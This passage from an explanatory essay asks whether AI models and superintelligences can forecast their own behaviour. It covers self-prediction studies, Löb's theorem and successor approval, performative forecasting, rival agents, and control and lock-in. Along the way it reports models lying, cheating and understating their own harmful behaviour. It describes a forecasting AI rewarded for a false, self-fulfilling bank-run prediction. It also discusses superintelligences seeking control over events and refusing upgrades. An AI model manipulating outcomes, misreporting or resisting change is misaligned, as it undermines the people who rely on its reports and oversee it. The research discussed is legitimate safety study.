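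The broadest test so far found no sign of an advantage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models gave in to pressure, cheated on tasks, lied and so on in many situations, then asked the models to predict these rates. The 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions were useless for telling which situations were riskier.

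| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
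| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

So looking at how other models had behaved was a better way to predict a model's behaviour than asking the model itself. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

On some tests of AI agents, self-predictions were poor even though the models differed enough for self-knowledge to matter. Almost all the variation that researchers could measure reliably on these tests was specific to the individual model. But the agents saw only the start of each task when they made their predictions, so part of the difficulty was predicting a long interaction.

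The models also made no special use of their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models how they had behaved in other situations, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same records. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the model was partly describing its earlier behaviour. Popper's machine had the same problem because its record was out of date.

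A model's self-reports can look more accurate when they come from the same conversation as the behaviour they describe. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that when models answered detailed questions in the same conversation, their answers matched their behaviour about as well as people's intentions match theirs. When the questions came in a separate conversation, the answers still matched the models' behaviour on honesty, but not on giving in to users.

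Researchers have a similar dispute about whether models can observe their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had to sort prompts by how strongly they "believed" two conflicting claims, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. In one version, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later processing, was right 50% of the time, so the task didn't require introspection.

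Singh and colleagues also questioned Lindsey's finding that Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had tampered with their internal activity. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards an idea. Four openly available models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been noticing that something was unusual without knowing what. The group could not repeat the test on the Claude model Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to it.

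### Forecasting their own success

Models also make a more practical forecast about themselves when they estimate whether they will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Claude models.

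The errors can be large. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. An agent that gave 77% for every task and succeeded at 22% of them would get a Brier score of

0.22 × 0.78 + (0.77 − 0.22)² = 0.47

which is far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An agent that knew its average success rate and nothing else would score 0.17.

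More information did not reliably improve the agents' predictions of their own success. They tended to distinguish successes from failures better before starting than when reviewing their finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking them to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, both errors grew by two or three points because the models' estimates fell less than their success rates did.

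Better self-forecasts would be useful in practice even if they were far from certain. Barkan and colleagues let models choose which tasks to attempt after the models had experienced some failures. Some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others did not. All of them chose fairly rationally given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mainly from overestimating how often they would succeed.

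## Foreseeing a future self that knows more

Even a machine that could predict its present self perfectly would find its later self harder to predict, because by then it will have learned new things. Karl Popper, who had argued in 1950 that a machine could not predict all its own future states, applied a similar idea to human history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957, Spanish translation *La miseria del historicismo*, 1972), he attacked the belief that scholars can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. The core of his argument is short:

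1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper found line 2 convincing in itself, because anyone who knows today what scientists will discover tomorrow has already made the discovery. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a more complicated proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The predictor would get the answer only after the event, too late to count as a prediction. He thought the same was true of a society of predictors.

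Popper's argument covers only events that new knowledge could influence, so it does not rule out all social prediction. An economist can still predict what will happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, unlike human society.

A superintelligence would presumably make discoveries much faster than people do, so Popper's argument would apply to it over shorter periods. If it made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, its world could be very different by December because of things nobody knew in January. The argument would weaken only if there began to be less left to discover.

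### Foreseeing a discovery without making it

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that line 2 is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. Suppose a teacher tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that people will discover anything unforeseen. They probably will, but the evidence for that comes from history.

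People can also foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it.

Mathematics offers a better test, because people often state a problem long before anyone solves it. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data roughly fit a constant 1% chance per year of settling any given conjecture. At that rate, half of the conjectures would still be open after 69 years. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal) uses a similar list and estimates that settling half would take 117 years.

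A forecaster can say that mathematicians will probably settle many of today's open problems, and roughly when, without knowing any of the proofs. But the timing is very imprecise. If mathematicians settled 1% of the remaining conjectures each year, a quarter of today's conjectures would be settled within 29 years, but another quarter would stay open for more than 139.

Hisano and Sornette also gave a 41% chance that by 2024 someone would settle P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly. Nobody did, and their estimate seems too high even on their own model. If a problem has a 1% chance of being settled each year, the chance of settling it within 53 years is 41%, and mathematicians posed this one in 1971. But by 2012 it had gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the chance for the remaining 12 was only about 11%. Allowing for a growing number of mathematicians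 would raise that only slightly.

They warned that mathematics changes too much over time, and the data are too sparse, to draw firm conclusions. AI has made this problem worse. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. According to Fortune (2026), his function meets the conjecture's condition everywhere but sends three different points to the same place.

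If each of 84 open conjectures had a 1% chance of being settled in a given year, mathematicians would settle at least one in more than half of all years, so one famous result in a year is unremarkable in itself. But AI helped with this one, and a rate based on centuries of human work is a poor guide to how fast people with AI will solve problems.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers foresaw the change in general terms when he predicted that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematical research during the next century. The Decoder reports that GPT 5.6 Pro has now twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

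Popper's argument therefore limits predictions of what a discovery will be more than predictions of whether or when someone will make it. Knowing whether and when is often enough. A bank that relies on encryption needs to know whether someone will find a fast way to break its codes, and roughly when, but not how the method works. If a discovery answers a question nobody has asked yet, though, a forecaster can't even name the event to predict.

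### Why expected changes of mind cancel out

A predictor can also forecast its own future forecasts. Suppose it gives a bill a 0.3 chance of passing, and an influential senator will announce her position tomorrow. There is a 25% chance that she will support the bill, which would raise its chance of passing to 0.8. If she doesn't, the chance will be some lower number *x*. The predictor's probability today must equal the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is:

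0.3 = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × x

This gives *x* = 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13.

The predictor can foresee that its probability will probably fall, since there is a 75% chance that the senator won't support the bill. But the likely small fall exactly balances the unlikely large rise, so the predictor can't expect its probability to change on average. If it did, it would already have a reason to change its forecast. For example, a person who expects to raise their estimate of AI progress again next year should raise it today.

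It can also foresee how much its view may move. The average squared change is

0.25 × 0.5² + 0.75 × 0.167² = 0.083

The predictor's expected Brier score will improve by the same amount, from 0.21 today to an average of about 0.127 after the announcement. A predictor can therefore know how much better its later self will forecast, on average, without knowing what that later self will believe.

### When should a predictor trust its later self?

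In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger rule, the reflection principle. If *A* is some event and *r* is a probability, then

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r

In words, you should give an event a 70% chance now, on the supposition that you will later give it a 70% chance. Averaging over all possible values of *r* gives the rule in the senator example.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the bill passes. A man values it at 30 cents today, but he is certain to value it at 40 cents tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from him today for 30 cents and sell it back to him tomorrow for 40, so the man loses 10 cents whether or not the bill passes.

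The principle fails when the later self is less reliable. The philosopher William Talbott gave the example of someone who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner. In a year, he will have forgotten the meal, and if he eats spaghetti one night in ten, he will think there is a 10% chance that he ate it this evening. That is no reason for him to doubt it today. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people certain they can fly. Someone about to take it should not conclude that she will be able to fly.

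So a predictor should trust its later self only if that self has kept its old evidence and will draw sound conclusions from any new evidence. A machine could avoid forgetting by keeping good records. But a machine that rewrites its way of reasoning must also work out whether the change is more like learning or taking the drug. It can't find out by asking the new version, which might be confident in both cases.

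Another gap in the averaging rule is that it assumes, as standard probability theory does, that the predictor already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could know exactly how the machine works and still not know where the ball will come out, because working through all the steps would take too long. Much of what a superintelligence learns might come from working out the consequences of what it already knows, without any new observations.

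### Approving a successor

These problems matter most when a machine improves itself or builds a smarter successor. Like Deep Blue's programmers, the machine has to approve the new design without knowing what choices the new system will make. Soares and Fallenstein argue that engineers might be able to prove that a drone will obey certain rules, but that an artificial general running a whole war would be much harder to check, because it will devise plans its designers never considered.

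Yudkowsky (2016) uses "Vingean reflection" to mean reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one can't predict. An ordinary case would be a chess program that could reason about itself. It would not know what it would think if it spent another minute on a move, but it would have to expect those thoughts to help it win.

A designer that can't predict which actions its successor will take can reason about all the possible actions together. It might be able to conclude that the successor will take an action only after proving it safe. The designer then needs to know that the successor's proofs are reliable.

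### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The designer cannot trust a successor just because it uses the same rules of proof as the designer. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem applies to any formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic and can check its own proofs. For any statement P, if T can prove "If T proves P, then P is true", then T can also prove P.

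The proof begins by supposing that T can prove "If T proves P, then P is true."

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "If T proves L, then P is true."
2. If T proved L, it could check the proof, so it would also prove that it had proved L. Together with L itself, this would give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "If T proves L, then T proves P."
3. Combining this with the starting assumption, T proves "If T proves L, then P is true."
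4. But this is just what L means, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves "T proves L." It then follows from line 3 that P is true, so T has proved P.

Suppose a formal system T could prove, for every statement, that if T proves the statement, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "This dangerous action is safe." A consistent system, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. So a designer that relies on T can't use T to justify trusting a successor's proofs in T.

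A machine can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Logicians can strengthen a system T by adding the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A machine using the stronger system can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the stronger system itself. A machine that started with ten layers of these added assumptions could approve a successor with nine, which could approve one with eight, and so on until the last machine could not approve any. Each generation would have to use weaker rules of proof than the one before, even though it would be smarter.

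### Partial answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which build successors like themselves, potentially without end. They also gave ways to avoid running out of layers, such as an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next.

But a machine can also trust its future self too much. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If every day it is certain that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it never presses it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents this as the opposite of the failure that comes from Löb's theorem. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason tend to put things off forever. The results also apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any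 option that is good enough.

In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares argued that theorists should study models in which an agent can't work out its successor's actions in advance. Standard decision theory doesn't provide such a model because it assumes that agents already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Fallenstein and Soares focused on agents that use formal proofs, though they thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

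*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaced proof with probability. It describes a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. The program treats its probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

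Over time, the program's present probabilities come to match the average it expects of its later ones, even if it learns only by further computation. It also acquires a kind of self-trust. If it supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 0.9, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9 on that supposition. This is close to van Fraassen's principle, but for a reasoner that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs. The program avoids Löb's obstacle because its self-trust is only approximate.

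This is the most encouraging result on whether a machine can trust its later self, but it has large limits. It holds in the long run and doesn't guarantee that the program's beliefs are sensible on any particular day. The program is also far too slow to use. Most importantly, the theorem applies to the same program after more thinking, not to a new design, and it covers the program's future beliefs but not its future goals.

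*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this and still give a plausible account of human-like belief.

### Checking for real improvements

A machine could also test each proposed update before accepting it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic checker that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They imagine an update that, like the counterpredictive device, runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, performing badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result still holds if the checker makes some decisions at random.

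A checker that demands a proof of improvement would never accept a bad update, but it would miss infinitely many good ones. Practical checkers instead run tests with a time limit, and these can go wrong even when nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but always takes longer than the limit allows. Each update makes it fast at one more task, and also makes it unable to solve another:

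| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The checker counts only the tasks solved within the time limit, so it rates every update as an improvement even as the program loses half of its abilities. Occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

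Moser and colleagues' proof is about checkers that must work for every possible update without consulting a person, and they don't claim that self-improvement is impossible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improving systems most need an accurate model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves. Today's language models seem far from having such a model, since they often predict their own behaviour no better than other models can.

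### Is a superintelligence better placed than people?

Before each improvement, a superintelligence would be partly in the position of people before they build one. It could expect its successor to be more capable without knowing what the successor would discover or do. But it might know more about its successor's design and goals than people would know about its own.

Knowing its own design may give a superintelligence less of an advantage than it seems. The company that built it could have the same files, so the superintelligence would have an advantage only if it understood them better. It probably would, but access alone would not be enough, because if training had produced the superintelligence, nobody would have written down how it makes decisions.

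Knowing the goals could be worth much more. In the chess example with a gap of 800 rating points, not knowing whether the stronger program was playing to win or to lose cut the forecast of its score from 0.99 to 0.5. If the probability that it is playing to win is *r*, the forecast is

0.99r + 0.01(1 − r)

Suppose a machine plays to win now, and each upgrade has an independent chance of making it play to lose from then on. The table shows its forecast for its successor after 50 upgrades, if the rating gap stays the same:

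| Chance that each upgrade keeps the goal | Chance that the goal survives 50 upgrades | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.99 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 8% | 0.09 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the advantage can disappear. At 99% per upgrade, the machine can forecast its next version's result well, but its forecast for the fiftieth is not much better than a guess. Real goals could also change in many more ways than from winning to losing. But a machine that wanted to protect its goals could refuse any upgrade it didn't trust, and people may not have that choice once a superintelligence exists.

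New knowledge could also change a goal without anyone editing it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system later replaces its atomic model of the world with quantum physics, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new theory, and different answers could lead it to act differently. The earlier system can't check the answer because it hasn't discovered the new theory yet.

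## When the prediction or the predictor changes the outcome

A superintelligence would help cause the future it was trying to forecast. People would react to what it announced, rivals would try to outguess it, and it could steer events itself. The box that flashes the opposite of the predicted light shows that a reaction can defeat every forecast. But people rarely react in such a contrary way, and steering events can make the future easier to predict.

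### Forecasts that survive publication

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can make itself false. For example, if farmers read that wheat will be expensive next year, they may plant more and bring the price down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, replied that a forecaster can often account for people's reactions in the forecast.

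Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote. Some of her supporters then decide that she can manage without them, and her actual share is

0.6 − 0.2p

Suppose that when a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, she actually gets 0.6 − 0.2p. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets only 48%. If the pollster announces 50%, she gets 50%, because p = 0.5 solves p = 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it is a fixed point.

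*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on forecasts that influence their own outcomes, retraces Simon's argument that a fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous. This means that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If R(p) is the actual share when the pollster announces *p*, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the pollster announces 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, so R(0) − 0 is zero or positive.
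2. If the pollster announces 1, the result cannot be higher than the forecast, so R(1) − 1 is zero or negative.
3. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the gap R(p) − p moves from one to the other without jumping, so somewhere on the way it is exactly zero.

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many crops.

The proof shows that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know every equation, including how much the public will believe the forecast. For elections, even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether leading parties tend to gain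 or lose support.

Trial and error sometimes works. If the pollster starts at 60% and keeps replacing the forecast with the result it would produce, the forecasts go 60%, 48%, 50.4%, 49.92%, and soon settle at 50%. If the public reacts more strongly, so that the actual share is 1 − p, the fixed point is still 50%, but the forecasts alternate between 60% and 40% forever.

A forecaster who is unsure how strongly people will react to a forecast may be most accurate with one that is slightly biased. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that more extreme forecasts can provoke larger and less predictable reactions. Suppose inflation will end up 3 points above target if the central bank does nothing. If a forecaster predicts an overshoot of *F* points, the bank will remove 0.5F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5F. The unbiased forecast is 2, because the bank then removes 1 point on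 average, leaving 2. A forecast of 1.8 is too low by 0.3 points on average, but its average squared error is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the unbiased forecast.

### When the reaction jumps

Without continuity, a fixed point may not exist. Suppose the candidate's supporters turn out in large numbers only when they think she is losing, so that she gets 55% if the forecast puts her below 50% and 45% otherwise. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no published forecast can be correct.

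Small jumps do little harm. Vote shares move in tiny steps because votes come in whole numbers, but a forecaster can still get within one step of the truth. Large jumps are more serious, and they are common wherever a forecast triggers a decision, such as an evacuation. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think people's reactions are so seldom continuous that the 1954 results rarely apply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

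Perdomo shows that forecasters can cope with jumps if they randomise. In the election example, a pollster could announce 49.9% in half of such elections and 50% in the other half. The candidates' actual shares would average 50%, almost exactly the average forecast. But each forecast would still be wrong by about five points. Perdomo acknowledges this weakness, and proves that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in the results.

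His method also has to learn how people react from many similar cases, and halving its error takes about four times as many. A hospital that predicts heart disease could collect thousands of cases, but nobody will have that many for a first superintelligence announcing its plans.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

Some reactions have several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and savers who empty their accounts because they expect others to do so are trackers. If everyone in a group is a tracker, a forecast they all believe can come true even if it would have been wrong had nobody heard it.

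Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. If the newspaper prints a chance *p*, the actual chance becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts are accurate once readers have reacted. The AI can publish 10% or 90% and be right either way, and whether the bank survives may depend on which it publishes.

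The Brier score does not reward the AI for sparing the bank. The table shows the expected score for several forecasts, using the same formula. Lower scores are better.

| Printed chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score. The best score goes to the AI's forecast that a run is certain, which is false and ruinous because publishing it makes a run 95% likely.

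The first part of the expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², is normally out of the forecaster's hands. Here the forecast changes the actual chance *q*, so the forecaster can reduce that part by making the event more certain, and may accept some dishonesty in exchange. If *s* is the amount by which the actual chance rises for each unit rise in the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score satisfies

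p − q = s(p − ½)

unless it is 0 or 1. For example, if *s* is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is 90%, the actual chance is only 82%. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Like other "proper" scoring rules, the Brier score gives the best expected score to an honest forecast as long as forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule guarantees that honesty scores best once forecasts can affect events. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, provided there is a limit on how strongly people react. But the rule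 has to penalize some errors enormously more than others, as if a human expert stood to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. No rule can keep forecasts close to honest in this way for questions with three or more possible answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits, but also only for yes-or-no questions.

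Developers could instead train a system to match whatever happened after its previous forecast, without rewarding it for changing what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this training leads to a fixed point. The system's forecasts are then honest, but its starting point determines which fixed point it reaches. If the newspaper's AI starts at 50%, the actual chance is 47.6%, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual chance is 71.8%, and the corrections raise the forecast to 90%.

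The post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how users of an imaginary machine called the Predict-O-Matic could create a self-fulfilling prophecy by accident. They keep asking the same question and getting different answers, until the machine reaches a fixed point, where the answer stops changing. The post suggests asking instead what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. This removes the feedback, but people can check the answer only when they really do ignore it.

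*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that rejecting any forecast that leads to a bad outcome would give a predictor an incentive to look for futures that are easy to predict and only seem good to the people reading about them. People are poor judges of complicated futures. They may also act on a forecast they dislike, since someone who reads that a bank will fail is often wise to withdraw their money.

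For a superintelligence with a large audience, publishing a forecast would therefore be partly a decision. This gives it an advantage over people forecasting the same event. Suppose people know that the newspaper's AI will print either 10% or 90%, but have no idea which. Their best forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the AI's expected score is 0.09.

### Rivals who learn from each other

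Rivals try to outwit whoever is predicting them, which newspaper readers don't usually do. In the game of matching pennies, players A and B each secretly choose heads or tails. If the coins match, B pays A a dollar, and otherwise A pays B. A player who can guess the other's choice wins, so both do best to choose at random with equal odds. Each can then predict the other's odds perfectly and still be unable to predict the other's next choice.

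*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that even predicting the odds can become impossible when neither player knows how much the other values the prizes. In this version, the players win treats instead of dollars. If the coins match, B buys A a treat. If A chooses heads and B tails, B gets a coke, and if A chooses tails and B heads, B gets a bag of chips.

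Suppose B values the coke at 1 and the chips at 1.2, and loses 1 whenever she has to buy something. If she thinks A will choose heads with probability *h*, her expected gains are

heads: 1.2(1 − h) − h

tails: h − (1 − h)

The two gains are equal only when *h* is exactly 11/21, or about 0.524, so a perfectly rational player randomises only if she thinks *h* has that value. If she thinks it is 0.52, she should choose heads every time, and if she thinks it is 0.53, she should choose tails every time.

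For players who care only about today's game, the rest of the argument is short:

1. After any number of days, B has seen only a limited record of past choices, and that record leads her to one particular forecast of A.
2. Her tastes could have taken any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they make her exactly indifferent at that forecast is zero. The same is true of A.
3. So both players choose heads or tails for certain.
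4. Suppose both forecasts are good. If A expects tails, A chooses tails to match. B foresees this and chooses heads, so A's forecast was wrong. The same happens if A expects heads.

Foster and Young then prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, however they learn. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young conclude that forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, though the theorem doesn't give the size of that fraction.

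The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that players do learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to satisfy. For example, if each player believes the other tosses a weighted coin every day, both will respond by choosing one side for certain, so neither is doing what the other believes possible.

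The theorem assumes that the players see only each other's actions, so it does not cover players who can inspect each other's tastes or code. It also assumes that they never give up even a tiny gain. If both were content to toss fair coins, each would know the other's odds, and B would give up only 0.05 a game. The proof covers conflicts in which one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, although Foster and Young extend a weaker version to many other games. An onlooker may also predict the players quite well, because their average behaviour can settle into a regular pattern even while they keep mispredicting each other.

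More intelligence would not help, because the players are already perfectly rational. If several superintelligences of similar strength competed for the same things, each could be far better than people at predicting the weather or human voters and still fail to predict the others. Each would also have reason to keep its plans secret or base some choices on random numbers. Wolpert's result that two devices cannot both be certain to infer each other suggests a similar limit.

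Even rivals may share some interests. Two systems that both want to avoid a collision have good reason to be predictable, just as drivers agree to keep to one side of the road. They could also show each other their code, if each could be sure that the other was really running it. A world with several superintelligences might therefore be more predictable where their interests coincide than where they conflict. Each superintelligence would still find its own future harder to predict than if it had no equals.

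### Control as a substitute for prediction

An agent with no equals can often make the future predictable by acting on it. People can forecast the temperature in their living room next January better than the temperature outside because they have a thermostat.

Suppose that some quantity doubles at each step and also receives a random shock with a standard deviation of 1:

next value = 2 × present value + shock

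An onlooker knows the starting value and wants to forecast the value after ten steps. Each shock doubles at every later step, so by the end the first one is 512 times its original size. The variances of the ten shocks add up to

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

and the standard deviation is the square root of this, about 591.

Now suppose an agent observes the value at each step and subtracts twice that amount. This cancels the doubling and leaves only the newest shock, so the value after ten steps has a standard deviation of 1. The agent can predict at the start that the final value will be close to zero, and its forecast is almost 600 times more precise than the onlooker's. It can do this without knowing any more than the onlooker about future shocks, because it corrects for each one after seeing it.

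The strongest reason to expect a superintelligence to foresee its own future better than people can is that it could make its predictions come true. It could forecast that it would still be running in ten years, or that a certain factory would be finished, because it intended to deal with whatever got in the way. Many different goals would give it a reason to seek this control over events.

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post on the limits of superintelligence made a similar point. One argued that a chaotic system is also steerable, because a tiny push in the right place has large effects later. In the doubling example, a push of 1 at the start changes the value ten steps later by 1,024. But steering far ahead with a single push requires very precise knowledge of the system. Without it, another reader replied, control lasts only as long as the agent keeps intervening. Heninger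 and Johnson had suggested that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. One reader proposed that if a machine has to keep correcting someone's behaviour, a nature retreat might be enough to end its influence.

Delay quickly weakens control. In the table, the agent reacts to information that is some number of steps old:

| Age of the agent's information | Standard deviation of the value after ten steps |
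|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 |
| 1 step | 2.2 |
| 3 steps | 9.2 |
| 5 steps | 37 |
| 9 steps | 591 |

The agent does no better than the onlooker when its information is nine steps old. A system that controls one building can react almost at once, but one that controls several star systems would have to wait years for news. It could keep control of fast-changing events only by relying on local copies of itself.

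The agent's control also depends on its strength. Suppose the agent can change the value by at most 10 at each step. It will cope with ordinary shocks almost indefinitely. But if one exceptional shock takes the value to 12, doubling makes it 24 and the agent can bring it down only to 14. Even without further shocks, the next values are 18, 26 and 42, and the agent can't regain control. A rival that pushes just as hard in the opposite direction cancels the agent's efforts, and the spread returns to 591.

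As with Stockfish, people who knew a superintelligence's goal could share much of the foresight it gets from controlling an outcome. An onlooker who knows that the agent can control the value and wants it at zero can make the same forecast as the agent, with the same standard deviation of 1. If the onlooker instead thinks the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the standard deviation is about 500. So control helps a superintelligence forecast better than people mainly if it knows its goals and they don't.

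### Lock-in

The extreme case of control is lock-in, in which some feature of the world stays stable for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

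Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI systems could store its founding values digitally, make many copies, and repair any copy that differed from the rest. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and once a year the system restores the version held by the majority. With three copies, the chance that at least two are corrupted in the same year is about 3 in a million, so the instruction would probably be lost within a million years. With 11 copies, the chance of losing it in that time is less than one in a billion.

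An institution also has to stay in power. Finnveden and his co-authors thought it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claimed only that lock-in would be feasible.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that events within our lifetimes could have effects that last indefinitely. This could happen through AI-run institutions, rulers who do not age, or generations that design the values of the next. He also thought that technology might eventually stop causing upheavals, because a civilisation that had invented nearly everything would face few surprises.

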